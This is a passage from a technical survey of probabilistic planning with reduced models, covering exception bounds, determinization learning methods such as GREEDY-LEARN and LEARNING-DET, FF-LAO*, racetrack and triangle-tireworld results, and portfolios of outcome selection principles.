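The formula also leaves out planning time, on the assumption that each new plan is ready by the time the current action ends. If planning takes longer, the agent has to wait. Waiting may be harmless for a parked truck, but it can be dangerous for a robot that has just slid into the road.

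A third assumption is that the agent can recover from any outcome. If the problem has dead ends, or the labels create some in the reduced model, $V_{cp}$ may have no proper value without the cap $D$.

Resetting the counter also means that each new plan prepares for at most $k$ exceptions, however many have already occurred. This does little harm if exceptions are occasional slips that the agent can correct, but it fits less well when failures are lasting and their effects add up. *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) covers robots whose actuators, such as motors, can break down through use. It includes the likelihood of each failure in the Markov decision process itself, so that the planner can weigh the long-term consequences of losing an actuator before it happens.

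Pineda and Zilberstein introduced a different rule for when to replan in 2017, with FF-LAO*, a planner that combines LAO* with FF. The agent takes an action only if its plan covers the current state with the full allowance of $k$ exceptions. Otherwise it computes a new plan first, which usually means replanning after every exception. If $k$ is at least 1, the agent avoids actions chosen as if nothing could go wrong, but it has to wait for each new plan. Pineda and Zilberstein considered this rule more robust and noted that others, such as accepting a planned action for any value of $j$, might need less computation. They added that, as with almost all replanning methods, little can be guaranteed about the quality of the resulting behavior.

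### Planning during every action

The basic algorithm makes no use of the time while $j$ is above 0. In 2014, Pineda and Zilberstein suggested that the agent could start replanning at the first exception, or even earlier, by preparing for the most likely exceptions. Their 2019 paper extends this idea with an anytime variant. An anytime planner has an action ready whenever it is interrupted, and its plans improve with more time.

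The agent first plans for a set amount of time, then takes the action that looks best in $\langle s, k \rangle$ according to the current cost estimates. While it carries out this action, the planner works on a model whose dummy start state leads to all the action's possible outcomes, each with the counter at $k$. When the action ends, the agent interrupts the planner and again picks the action that looks best. Since it always chooses from a state with the full allowance of $k$ exceptions, it acts at $j = 0$ only if $k = 0$. A different weakness of this approach is that the estimates may still be far from the true costs after a short planning time.

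Pineda and Zilberstein also tried a version that raises the exception bound $k$ step by step, so the user doesn't have to choose it in advance. The planner starts with $k = 0$ and moves to the next bound once it has fully solved the model for a state at the current one. The agent acts on the solution for the highest bound solved so far.

### The racetrack

Most of the evidence about continual-planning cost comes from the racetrack, an old test problem from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. A car has to drive from a starting line to a finish line on a grid in as few moves as possible. Its state is its position and its speed in two directions. On each move, it can raise or lower its speed in each direction by one unit or leave it unchanged, which gives nine actions. The car may slip, so that its speed does not change, or the change may be off by one unit in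 one direction.

In the version in Pineda and Zilberstein's technical report, a car that hits a wall stops there and incurs an extra penalty on its next move. The car can recover from any single mistake, so the problem suits replanning, and good results on it are weak evidence of how well replanning works on problems with dead ends.

In their 2019 paper, Pineda and Zilberstein first examined how well the agent can do with $k = 0$. For three tracks, they compared the best possible determinization with the best model that has up to two primary outcomes per action. To keep the number of models manageable, they divided the nine actions into three groups by symmetry and gave all actions in a group the same labels. The table shows how far each model's continual-planning cost is above the optimum.

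| Track | States | Best model with $l = 1$ | Best model with $l = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 239 | 9.22% | 5.40% |
| Medium | 2,219 | 28.18% | 7.42% |
| Large | 24,587 | 48.91% | 11.53% |

These are the best models of their kind, so choosing a different single outcome for each group would not reduce the extra cost of determinization. A determinization must assume that an action either always slips or never slips, while a model with two primary outcomes lets the planner weigh both possibilities. The 2014 paper found the same pattern for three goals on another track, where the best determinization cost 14 to 29 percent more than the optimum and the best two-outcome model cost 1 to 7 percent more.

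The gap was also wider on larger tracks in the 2019 test. Three tracks are too few to establish a trend, especially as they also differ in shape, but the result is a reason not to judge a determinization by its performance on a small problem.

### Trading planning time for a better plan

Pineda and Zilberstein tested the effect of allowing exceptions on a second track, which had 34,897 states and three alternative goals, G1 to G3. The car slipped with probability 0.1 and made the other kind of error with probability 0.05. They solved all the models with LAO* and chose the primary outcomes with a learning method run on a smaller track. With $l = 1$, the primary outcome of every action was the intended one. With $l = 2$, slipping was also primary for actions that change the speed in only one direction.

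The costs below are exact. The planning times are averages over 500 simulated runs and include all replanning. The 2019 paper gives no unit for these times, but they appear to be in milliseconds, as in the 2014 paper.

| Model | Cost, G1 | Cost, G2 | Cost, G3 | Time, G1 | Time, G2 | Time, G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 16.03 | 14.96 | 20.00 | 7,610 | 8,244 | 6,813 |
| $k=0$, $l=1$ | 19.16 | 20.14 | 23.83 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
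| $k=1$, $l=1$ | 16.42 | 15.51 | 20.69 | 26 | 136 | 126 |
| $k=2$, $l=1$ | 16.19 | 15.12 | 20.30 | 495 | 1,309 | 1,723 |
| $k=3$, $l=1$ | 16.10 | 15.03 | 20.15 | 3,640 | 4,871 | 8,093 |
| $k=0$, $l=2$ | 18.35 | 19.28 | 24.09 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| $k=1$, $l=2$ | 16.35 | 15.40 | 20.51 | 120 | 151 | 489 |
| $k=2$, $l=2$ | 16.26 | 15.15 | 20.31 | 1,978 | 1,138 | 5,306 |
| $k=3$, $l=2$ | 16.08 | 15.01 | 20.21 | 7,285 | 4,400 | 18,501 |

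The first exception brings the largest improvement. The determinization ($k = 0$) has a cost 19 to 35 percent above the optimum, while $k = 1$ comes within 4 percent for every goal. With $l = 1$, the planner is still at least 50 times faster than with the full model. If about 15 percent of moves go wrong, a run of 16 moves has two or three exceptions, so plans with $k = 1$ must often run out of exceptions, and replanning makes up for almost all of the resulting loss.

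Further increases in $k$ reduce the cost by less and add more planning time. With $k = 3$ and $l = 1$, the cost is within 1 percent of the optimum, but planning for G1 and G2 takes about half as long as with the full model. For G3, the extra copies of each state make planning slower than with the full model (8,093 against 6,813), and with $l = 2$ it takes almost three times as long.

In these runs, each planner had as much time as it needed. Pineda and Zilberstein therefore repeated the test with the anytime variant, using LRTDP and a fixed planning time per action. They tested times from 0.05 to 6.4 seconds, doubling at each step, and averaged the costs over 10,000 simulations. With 0.2 seconds or less per action, the model with $k = 1$ and $l = 1$ was significantly better than all the others. From 0.8 seconds on, it performed about as well as the models with $k = 1$, $l = 2$ and $k = 2$,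 $l = 1$. The full model needed at least 3.2 seconds per action to match these three.

In the plots in Pineda's dissertation, the costs for G1 range from about 16.0 to 16.8, so even the worst plotted combination of model and time was only about 5 percent above the optimum. For G2 and G3 the range is closer to 20 percent. The plots omit the models with a fixed $k = 0$. These models were small enough to be solved completely at the shortest time setting, so extra time did not help, and they remained worse than all the others. The version that starts at $k = 0$ and raises the bound did benefit from more time. It did not beat the best fixed models, but Pineda and Zilberstein suggest it for cases in which a good value of $k$ is hard to guess.

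### When planning time counts as a cost

If an agent's goal is to finish early, its total time matters, including any time spent waiting for a plan. In 2014, Pineda and Zilberstein measured this total on a track of about the same size. They assumed that each action takes one second, so a second of waiting adds as much to the total as one more move. They counted planning time only when it delayed the car. The table gives the average total over 50 simulations.

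| Method | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, value iteration | 23.64 | 23.92 | 27.07 |
| Full model, LAO* | 19.28 | 17.85 | 21.93 |
| $k=0$, $l=1$ | 18.82 | 18.76 | 26.12 |
| $k=0$, $l=2$ | 17.62 | 15.97 | 23.53 |
| $k=1$, $l=1$ | 14.58 | 13.78 | 18.91 |
| $k=1$, $l=2$ | 14.88 | 13.82 | 19.16 |

Both models with $k = 1$ came within 4 percent of a lower bound, the cost of driving optimally with no planning time. The determinization was at least 30 percent above this bound. For G2 and G3, the determinization did worse than LAO* with the full model, even though the car waited about four seconds for LAO* and only a few thousandths of a second for the determinization.

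The conditions of the test made $k = 0$ look somewhat worse than necessary. In the algorithm, a planner with $k = 0$ prepares for the results of every action, including exceptions, while the action is under way. In the test, however, these planners had no action ready after an exception, so a quick reactive plan stopped the car, and Pineda and Zilberstein added the cost of stopping to the total. The stops explain only part of the gap, because the exact costs from 2019 don't include them and the determinization's cost is still at least 19 percent above the optimum.

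Reduced models have the largest advantage over the full model when actions are fast and planning is slow. For G1, LAO* spent 4.9 seconds on planning. If each action took ten seconds instead of one, that planning time would add only about 0.5 to the cost, and the full model would cost about 14.9, compared with 14.6 for $k = 1$ and $l = 1$.

The 2014 comparison also combines two possible savings, because the planners with $k = 1$ had a smaller model and could plan while the car was moving, whereas LAO* had to finish before the start. The technical report separates them by letting an agent plan with the full model during execution. On a track with about 78,000 states, where the cheapest action took 250 milliseconds, Pineda and Zilberstein measured these total costs:

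| Method | Driving | Waiting for a plan | Total | Above the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAO*, full model, all planning first | 57.43 | 41.80 | 99.23 | 73% |
| Most-likely-outcome determinization with replanning | 78.07 | 1.31 | 79.38 | 38% |
| LAO*, full model, planning while driving | 62.23 | 1.00 | 63.23 | 10% |

Planning while driving therefore removed most of the waiting without reducing the model. It even coped with a problem that LAO* ran out of memory trying to solve in advance. In this problem, a traveler crosses a network of 49 roads, any of which may turn out to be blocked by bad weather. When LAO* planned during the journey, with 500 milliseconds per action, it reached the goal in 18 of 20 runs at an average cost of about 152, compared with 188 for the determinization.

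A smaller model still helps when there is little time for each action. In the 2019 anytime test, planning during execution was allowed with both the full model and the reduced ones, but the full model gave much worse results until there were several seconds per action. Pineda and Zilberstein also note that the two methods can work together, since planning during execution gradually extends the part of the problem that an incomplete plan covers.

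### Why more detail can make things worse

A model closer to the full one does not always lead to better decisions. In the table of exact costs, adding a second primary outcome raised the cost in 5 of the 12 comparisons: G3 with $k = 0$ (from 23.83 to 24.09), all three goals with $k = 2$, and G3 with $k = 3$. Most of these increases are tiny, but they cannot be sampling errors, because the costs were computed from the Markov chain rather than estimated from simulations.

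A planner chooses by comparing actions, so a model that underestimates all their costs by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Correcting the estimate for only one action can reverse the ranking. Suppose a traveler can take a train for 2 or a bus for 3. Each is late with probability 0.3, and being late adds 10, so the true expected costs are 5 and 6. If "on time" is the only primary outcome for both and $k = 0$, the planner compares 2 with 3 and correctly chooses the train. If lateness also becomes primary for the train but not for the bus, the planner compares 5 with 3 and chooses the bus, which costs the traveler 1 more on average.

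Something similar may have happened on the racetrack. The second primary outcome was slipping, but only for actions that change the speed in one direction. Actions that change it in both directions slip just as often, but the model ignored this once $j$ was 0, so these actions may have looked better than they were compared with the others. Pineda and Zilberstein did not test this explanation.

Raising $k$ worked more reliably. In the racetrack table, each step from 0 to 3 lowered the cost, for every goal and both values of $l$. But Pineda and Zilberstein note in their 2017 paper that there is no guarantee of this, and that one can construct problems in which a higher $k$ leads to a worse plan. They give no example, but a simple one is a driver who has to choose between two roads:

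- The north road costs 2. With probability 0.5 a gate is closed, and waiting for it to open costs 10. The true expected cost is $2 + 0.5 \cdot 10 = 7$.
- The south road has two stretches that cost 1.5 each, and on each of them the car gets a flat tire with probability 0.5. The driver has one spare and can fit it at no cost, but after a second flat the car needs a tow for 20. The true expected cost is $3 + 0.25 \cdot 20 = 8$.

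A closed gate and a flat tire are exceptions. The table shows what the driver would do for different values of $k$.

| $k$ | Estimate, north | Estimate, south | Choice | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | north | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | south | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | north | 7 |

With $k = 0$ the planner ignores the risks of both roads and happens to choose the better one. With $k = 1$ it accounts fully for the gate, which is one exception, but still ignores the tow, which takes two, so it chooses the south road. Replanning after the first flat doesn't help, because the driver is already on that road. The south road loses its false advantage only when $k$ is large enough to include the second flat.

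## Learning which outcomes to keep for a whole domain

A reduced model works well only if it has suitable primary outcomes, and these are not always the obvious ones. Pineda and Zilberstein developed two methods that learn primary outcomes from a small problem and then use them throughout a domain, a family of problems with the same kinds of actions. They illustrate the need for such methods mainly with the triangle tireworld, a driving puzzle that Little and Thiébaux published in 2007.

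### Planning for a flat tire on every move

The car starts at one corner of a triangular network of one-way roads and has to reach another corner. It may get a flat tire after each move, and it then needs a spare to continue. The shortest route follows one side of the triangle and has no spares. The longest route follows the other two sides and has a spare at every stop, which makes it the most reliable, as *Action Schema Networks* (2017) notes. In instance $n$ of the puzzle, the short route takes $2n$ moves and the long one takes $4n$.

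Only driving involves chance, and it has two outcomes, so there are two determinizations. In one, every move causes a flat, and in the other, no move does. Pineda and Zilberstein compared the two in 2014 and again in 2019. The table shows how many runs reached the goal.

| Instance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, always flat (of 100) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
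| 2014, never flat (of 100) | 60 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019, always flat (of 50) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 28 |
| 2019, never flat (of 50) | 30 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Planning on the assumption that tires never go flat failed completely from the fifth instance on in 2014, and from the fourth on in 2019. Assuming they always go flat gave only one weak result, on the tenth instance in 2019, where LAO* ran out of time.

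If every move causes a flat in the reduced model, the car can continue only from places with a spare, so the planner has to choose the long route. On that route a flat never strands the car, so the car always reaches the goal. The planner overestimates the number of tire changes, but this does no harm because every other route risks a dead end.

The 2019 paper contradicts itself, giving 60 percent first as the chance of a flat and later as the chance of no flat. The code in the 2014 paper has 0.4 for a flat, and the results fit this figure. A flat on arrival at the goal is harmless, so a car on the short route succeeds if its first $2n-1$ moves cause no flat. With a 0.4 chance of a flat, the success rate is $0.6^{2n-1}$, or about 60, 22, 8, 3 and 1 percent for the first five instances. If the chance of a flat were 0.6, the first figure would be 40 percent. The outcome that works in the reduced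 model, a flat, is therefore the less likely one, so the most-likely-outcome rule would choose the wrong model.

### Problems that defeat replanning

FF-Replan's success had led to suggestions that replanning might be enough for probabilistic planning in general. Little and Thiebaux responded by describing a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems, on which a planner that removes chance loses information it needs. A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), summarizes their conditions:

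1. There is more than one route from the start to the goal.
2. Where the routes divide, the agent's choice of action affects which one it takes.
3. The agent can reduce its risk of reaching a dead end by choosing a different action, and both actions leave it some chance of reaching the goal.

Ordinary Blocksworld fails the third condition because the agent can always pick up a dropped block. Little and Thiébaux's simplest example that meets all three conditions is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is fatal with probability 0.4.

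Climbing down is the shorter plan, and a planner using either standard determinization chooses it because both leave out the risk, as in the river example. Little and Thiébaux also considered an all-outcomes form in which an outcome with probability $p$ costs $-\ln p$. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the lowest-cost plan follows the single most likely sequence of outcomes that reaches the goal. A safe climb costs $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ and calling for help costs 0, so the planner chooses to call for help.

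Robotics researchers still use a similar correction. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024) uses the all-outcomes form but penalizes plans for relying on unlikely outcomes.

But the correction scores each sequence separately. Suppose that one action leads to either of two safe roads with probability 0.5 each, and another reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and kills the agent with probability 0.4. The first action always succeeds, but the planner chooses the second because its successful sequence has a penalty of 0.51, compared with 0.69 for each of the first action's two sequences.

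Pineda and Zilberstein replied in 2017 that a well-chosen determinization can be optimal even for some of Little and Thiébaux's interesting problems, such as the triangle tireworld. The same is true of the person on the roof if the model keeps the fall. This reply shows that the failure came from fixed rules for choosing outcomes and not always from removing chance. The probabilities are still necessary, because the only way to tell which of the two tireworld models is right is to test the resulting plans in the full model.

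Little and Thiébaux's conditions also don't cover every problem on which determinization does badly. One example is the racetrack, where the car can recover from its mistakes.

### Why simple rules fail

Pineda and Zilberstein noted that keeping the worst outcome of every action would do poorly on the racetrack, although the success of "always flat" might suggest such a cautious rule. In Zeno Travel, the rule would keep only the failed attempts to board a plane, so nobody would ever board. For their 2014 tests of the compiler, they compared only two rules, keeping the least likely outcomes and keeping the most likely ones, on the first two instances of Zeno Travel and Blocksworld. The first rule was better for Zeno Travel and the second for Blocksworld.

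One of their examples shows how a rule can fail even in a single decision. An agent chooses between actions A and B, which both cost 1 and lead to a further cost. For A, the further cost is 10 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. For B, it is 5 or 95 with equal probability. The true expected costs are

$$1 + 0.9 \cdot 10 + 0.1 \cdot 100 = 20 \quad \text{(A)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + 0.5 \cdot 5 + 0.5 \cdot 95 = 51 \quad \text{(B)}.$$

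(The 2019 paper prints 19 for A, but 20 is correct.) The table shows all four determinizations.

| Kept for A | Kept for B | Estimate, A | Estimate, B | Choice | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 6 | B | 51 |
| 10 | 95 | 11 | 96 | A | 20 |
| 100 | 5 | 101 | 6 | B | 51 |
| 100 | 95 | 101 | 96 | B | 51 |

As with the robot beside the road, only one set of mixed labels works. Here, it is the set that is optimistic for A and pessimistic for B.

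### Deleting outcomes one at a time

The first of the two learning methods, GREEDY-LEARN, looks for a reduced model with a low continual-planning cost for a given $k$ and $l$. It works as follows:

1. Begin with every outcome primary, which is the full model, and record its cost $V_{opt}$.
2. For each remaining primary outcome, build the model that would result from removing it from the primary set.
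3. Reject this model if it contains a dead end. Otherwise, compute its exact continual-planning cost.
4. Make the deletion that gives the lowest cost, $V_{best}$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the stopping rule applies or every possible deletion would create a dead end.

Each action must also keep at least one primary outcome. The search starts with all outcomes because, if it started with none and added them one by one, the early models would have dead ends and their cost would be undefined.

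To look for dead ends, the program adds an artificial start state that can lead to every other state and links the goals back to it. If the goal is reachable from everywhere, every state can now reach every other. If not, the states fall into separate groups, which a standard graph algorithm can find quickly. This check is too strict for the full triangle tireworld, where a car with a flat and no spare is already at a dead end, so the method would reject every deletion. It becomes usable if the agent can give up at a fixed cost, which was 500 in the 2014 paper.

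The 2019 paper describes two different stopping rules. In the text, the deletions continue only while some action has more than $l$ primary outcomes and the rise in cost is below a tolerance $\tau$. In the program listing, the search stops only once every action has at most $l$ primary outcomes and the following condition also holds:

$$\frac{V_{best} - V_{opt}}{V_{opt}} > \tau$$

Pineda and Zilberstein's racetrack experiment seems to have followed the listing. With $l = 2$, the program kept deleting outcomes until each action had only one, because the cost was still within the tolerance. Pineda and Zilberstein then went back to the last model in which some action had two outcomes. The listing also checks the cost only after a deletion, so when the search ends because the cost exceeds the tolerance, it returns the first model over the tolerance.

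They set $\tau$ to 1.05, which in the printed formula allows the cost to increase by 105 percent. They may have meant the ratio $V_{best}/V_{opt}$, which would allow an increase of 5 percent. But the program accepted a determinization on a track with 1,367 states, while the best determinizations for their tracks with 239 and 2,219 states had costs 9 and 28 percent above the optimum, respectively. This suggests that the program may have used the looser limit, although the tracks are not directly comparable.

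Greedy search evaluates far fewer models than trying every combination. Ten actions with three outcomes each have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ determinizations, while GREEDY-LEARN would make 20 deletions and evaluate at most $30 + 29 + \dots + 11 = 410$ models. Each evaluation still requires a universal plan, so the method is meant for small problems. On the racetrack with $l = 1$, GREEDY-LEARN chose the most likely outcome of every action, which is the same result as the simplest rule gives.

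### Why the greedy search has no guarantee

Greedy methods often have guarantees when the quantity they maximize is submodular, meaning that adding an item to a set helps at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains that set. Pineda and Zilberstein used the choice between A and B to prove that the negative of the continual-planning cost is not submodular.

Suppose that a model with $k = 0$ keeps only the cost of 100 for A and the cost of 5 for B. The agent chooses B, at a true cost of 51. Adding A's cost of 10 to the model corrects the estimate for A to 20, but B still appears to cost 6, so the agent still chooses B and the gain is 0. If the model also contained B's cost of 95 from the start, the estimate for B would be 51, and the same addition would make the agent switch to A. The true cost would fall from 51 to 20, a gain of 31. The addition helps the larger set more because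 correcting the estimate for A is useful only if the estimate for B is also realistic.

This result removes a possible guarantee, but GREEDY-LEARN still solves this example. It starts from the full model, where the agent chooses A, and can delete A's cost of 100 and then B's cost of 5 without changing that choice.

Keeping the same outcomes for a whole domain can fail when an action is useful in more than one situation. Suppose an agent has two deliveries to make and can use a courier for each, at a cost of 10, 50 or 90 with equal probability. The first delivery can also go by van for 40, and the second by taxi for 60. A courier costs 50 on average, so the best plan is to use the van and then the courier, for an expected total of 90.

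With $k = 0$ and $l = 1$, the greedy search has three possible first deletions. Deleting the 50 leaves the estimate for the courier at 50, so nothing changes. Deleting the 10 raises the estimate to 70, and the agent switches to the taxi. Deleting the 90 lowers it to 30, and the agent stops using the van. Either switch raises the total to 100, so the search deletes the 50. It then has to keep either the 10 or the 90, and both lead to a total of 100. Keeping only the 50 would have given the optimal total of 90.

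### Trying every determinization

The second method, LEARNING-DET, avoids this problem by testing every determinization on a small instance. It simulates continual planning or replanning with each one in the full model, and estimates how often the agent reaches the goal and at what cost. It then chooses the determinization with the highest success rate, breaking ties by the lowest estimated cost. The method allows dead ends but caps their cost.

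The search is manageable because it assigns outcomes to action schemata, templates such as "drive from one place to a neighboring place", rather than to each separate drive. Five schemata with two outcomes each have only 32 determinizations, but 20 schemata with three outcomes each have about 3.5 billion.

Success takes priority over cost, so a determinization that succeeds in every simulation beats one that fails once, even if it costs ten times as much. The success rates are estimates, so the choice can depend on chance, and a rare failure may not appear in the simulations.

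### Combining LAO* with a fast classical planner

The 2008 competition problems were too large for LAO*. Even their determinizations were hard to solve optimally in a short time. Pineda and Zilberstein therefore used FF-LAO*, which calls FF wherever the reduced model no longer involves chance. This requires $l = 1$, so that each action has a single outcome once $j$ reaches 0. The planner works as follows:

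1. While $j$ is above 0, it searches as LAO* does and weighs all outcomes by their true probabilities.
2. When the search reaches a state with $j = 0$, it writes the rest of the problem as a classical planning problem and calls FF.
3. If FF finds a plan, it stores the action and the remaining cost for every state along that plan. If FF fails, it gives the state an infinite cost, or the cost $D$ if there is a cap.
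4. It passes these costs back through the search and continues until the policy is complete and its costs have settled.

If the reduced model has a policy that is certain to reach the goal from the start state, and FF-LAO*'s heuristic never overestimates costs in that model, FF-LAO* is guaranteed to find such a policy in finite time. In the proof, each state on a plan from FF acts as an extra goal with a fixed final cost, which leaves a problem that LAO* can solve.

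The policy may not be optimal, because FF does not always find an optimal plan. The guarantee also covers only the reduced model, not acting and replanning in the full model. In the experiments, Pineda and Zilberstein used a heuristic that can overestimate, so the guarantee did not apply even to the reduced models.

Schmalz, in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, introduces a replanner called CoGNeRe that uses techniques from operations research to provide guarantees that earlier replanners lack.

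### What the method learned

Pineda and Zilberstein ran LEARNING-DET on the first problem from each of four domains in the 2008 competition, with $k = 0$ and $D = 500$. It took at most about two minutes, including the time to solve that problem with the chosen determinization. The table lists the outcomes it chose and their true probabilities.

| Domain | Learned determinization |
|---|---|
| Triangle tireworld | Every move causes a flat (0.5) |
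| Zeno Travel | All five uncertain actions succeed (0.5, 0.25, 1/7, 1/15 and 1/25) |
| Blocksworld | Picking up a block fails (0.25), placing a tower on a block fails (0.9), and the other three uncertain actions succeed (0.75, 0.75 and 0.1) |
| Exploding Blocksworld | A block explodes when placed on the table (0.4) but not when placed on another block (0.9) |

No simple rule gives all of these choices. The method assumed the bad outcome for tires and the good outcome for flights. In Exploding Blocksworld, where an explosion destroys whatever is under the block, the learned model steers the planner toward stacking blocks, which is less risky than putting them on the table.

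The choice for Blocksworld is harder to explain. It treats an action that works one time in ten as reliable and another that works three times in four as useless. It may just have suited the one small problem the method learned from.

### The 2008 competition problems

The test used the first ten problems of each domain. Each planner had 20 minutes per problem to complete 50 runs. Besides FF-Replan and RFF, the comparison included SSiPP, which solves a small problem containing the states within a few steps of the current one. Each number in the table is the count of successful runs out of 500 for that domain.

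| Domain | FF-LAO* | FF-Replan, most likely | FF-Replan, all outcomes | RFF | SSiPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle tireworld | all | all | fell quickly with size | out of time on last three problems | fell quickly with size |
| Zeno Travel | all | almost none | all | almost none | almost none |
| Blocksworld | all | all | all | all | all |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 252 | 187 | 200 | 187 | 250 |

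In the first three domains, FF-LAO* did best with $k = 0$, which makes it essentially FF-Replan with a learned determinization. In each of these domains, one of the two standard forms of FF-Replan was equally successful. Learning the determinization removed the need to know in advance which form to use.

The most-likely-outcome form also benefited from luck in the triangle tireworld. The chance of a flat was 0.5 in this version, and the planner happened to break the tie in favor of the flat. Breaking it the other way would have made the success rate much lower.

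The results for Exploding Blocksworld are less favorable to the learning method. With $k = 0$, the learned determinization had any success on only three of the ten problems, so it succeeded in at most 150 runs, compared with 187 for the most-likely-outcome form. The labels that looked best on the first problem were therefore worse over the whole set than keeping the most likely outcomes. Allowing exceptions raised the learned determinization's total to 214 successes for $k = 1$ and 252 for $k = 3$. Pineda and Zilberstein did not report results for $k = 3$ with the most likely outcomes, so it's unclear how much the learned labels contributed to the 252 successes.

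They also tried each value of $k$ from 0 to 3 on the test problems themselves and reported the best, which favors FF-LAO*. Even without that advantage, its lead of two runs over SSiPP is too small to mean much. The test counted successes but not costs, and a run could last up to 2,500 actions, so a determinization that wasted many moves in Blocksworld could still get a perfect score.

Pineda and Zilberstein also compared FF-LAO* with FF-H+, which samples possible futures and solves each one as a classical problem. They could not obtain the code for FF-H+, so they relied on published figures. FF-LAO* succeeded in 1,078 runs with 20 minutes per problem, and FF-H+ succeeded in at most 1,084 with 30 minutes.

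### From small instances to large ones

Both learning methods assume that the outcomes that work best on a small instance also work best on larger ones. Pineda and Zilberstein call this a strong assumption, but they report in their 2019 article that it works in practice. In his dissertation, Pineda says more cautiously that it can work well.

The assumption holds in the triangle tireworld because instances of every size share the same structure, in which only one route has a spare at every stop. *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* notes that the domain's difficulty grows exponentially, so learning is also practical only on small instances. The domain is still used to test risky behavior, for example in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026), which contrasts fast but risky driving with safe but slow driving.

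Outcomes chosen from a small instance can be wrong for larger ones when a risk builds up with distance. Suppose a direct road has $n$ stretches. Each costs 1 and has a 0.02 chance of a breakdown that costs 50, so the expected cost of the road is $2n$. A detour has no breakdowns and costs $n + 10$. For $n = 5$ the direct road is better, at 10 compared with 15, so a method that learns from this instance will ignore breakdowns. For $n = 20$ the direct road costs 40 and the detour costs 30, but the planner still takes the direct road. If breakdowns were the only outcome kept, the planner would always choose the detour, even for $n = 5$, so no determinization suits both lengths.

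Research on learning whole policies suggests how often small instances are enough. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) starts with the smallest instance of a domain, learns a policy and tests it on larger ones. In 5 of 12 domains, the approach failed because policies from the smallest instances did not generalize and the solver could not handle larger ones. The five included spiky tireworld, a variant of the triangle tireworld, but not the triangle tireworld itself. This failure rate is for policies and may not apply to determinizations. But a similar check would suit LEARNING-DET, which could test its choice on a second, larger instance before using it on the rest.

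Learned policies have also done well in the triangle tireworld. *ASNets* (2019) describes neural networks that learn from small problems in a domain and act in larger ones. On the eighth instance, the networks' average cost was about 47, the expected cost of the long route if half of its 32 moves cause a flat. The best of four ordinary probabilistic planners in the same comparison reached the goal in 15 of 30 runs on that instance and in one of 30 on the tenth. The networks learn which action to take, so they need no planner once trained, whereas a learned determinization still needs a planner such as FF.

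In *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes* (2019), other researchers simplify a different part of the model. They address problems in which many variables change independently of the agent, and learn which of these the planner can ignore. They score each choice by the quality of the resulting behavior and by a cost, such as the number of variables or the planning time. LEARNING-DET's score omits planning time. This matters little when every candidate is a determinization, but would matter more in a search that also varied $k$ and $l$.

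An agent can behave differently in different states even when the labels apply to the whole domain. In another puzzle from *Action Schema Networks*, a driver delivers a pizza and returns past the same toll booths. Driving through without paying saves time but puts the return trip at risk. A planner that assumes the worst outcome of not paying will find the optimal plan, which is to pay on the way out but not on the way back, when the driver won't pass the booths again.

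Other problems need different labels in different states. In the example of the direct road and the detour, ignoring breakdowns is right for a short trip but wrong for a long one, even though the action is the same. Pineda and Zilberstein suggested in 2017 that the choice of determinization could depend on features of the state. In 2019, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein developed reduced models that apply different outcome selection principles to different state-action pairs.

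## Choosing a different simplification in each state

A small swerve barely affects a robot in an open hall but sends it into a wall in a narrow corridor. *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy, 2018) uses a building with both kinds of space as an example of why one rule for choosing outcomes may not suit a whole problem. A very simple model may be good enough for the hall, while the corridor may need a more detailed model or even the full one.

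Suppose, for illustration, that the hall has ten stretches and the corridor has two. As with the robot beside the road, going fast costs 1 per stretch and causes a swerve with probability 0.1, while going slowly costs 3 and causes a swerve with probability 0.02. A swerve adds 1 to the cost in the hall and 50 in the corridor. The robot should therefore go fast in the hall (an expected cost of 1.1 per stretch, against 3.02 for going slowly) and slowly in the corridor (4 per stretch, against 6 for going fast). The last column of the table shows how many sequences of outcomes a plan must allow for if each sequence leads to a different state.

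| Outcomes in the model | Hall | Corridor | True expected cost | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes everywhere | fast | slow | 19 | 4,096 |
| "No swerve" everywhere | fast | fast | 23 | 1 |
| "Swerve" everywhere | fast | fast | 23 | 1 |
| "No swerve" in the hall, all outcomes in the corridor | fast | slow | 19 | 4 |

Including the swerves in the hall multiplies the number of sequences by 1,024 without changing any decision, but the robot drives too fast in the corridor if the model leaves them out there.

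A limit on the number of exceptions doesn't distinguish the hall from the corridor either, because every exception counts the same. The chance of at least one swerve in the hall is 65 percent, so a plan with $k = 1$ would usually use up its one exception before the robot reached the corridor, and the robot would need a new plan on the way.

### Principles, portfolios and selectors

An outcome selection principle determines how many outcomes of an action $a$ in a state $s$ the reduced model keeps, and which ones. One principle keeps only the most likely outcome, another keeps the two that look best according to a heuristic, and a third keeps them all. The planner then renormalizes the probabilities of the remaining outcomes.

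A portfolio $Z$ is a finite set of two or more principles. Saisubramanian and colleagues took the idea from portfolios of algorithms, which combine several programs because no single one is best on every problem. A model selector $\Phi$ assigns a principle from the portfolio to each pair of state and action, and this determines the transition probabilities of the reduced model:

$$\Phi : S \times A \to Z, \qquad T'(s' \,|\, s,a) = T_{\Phi(s,a)}(s' \,|\, s,a)$$

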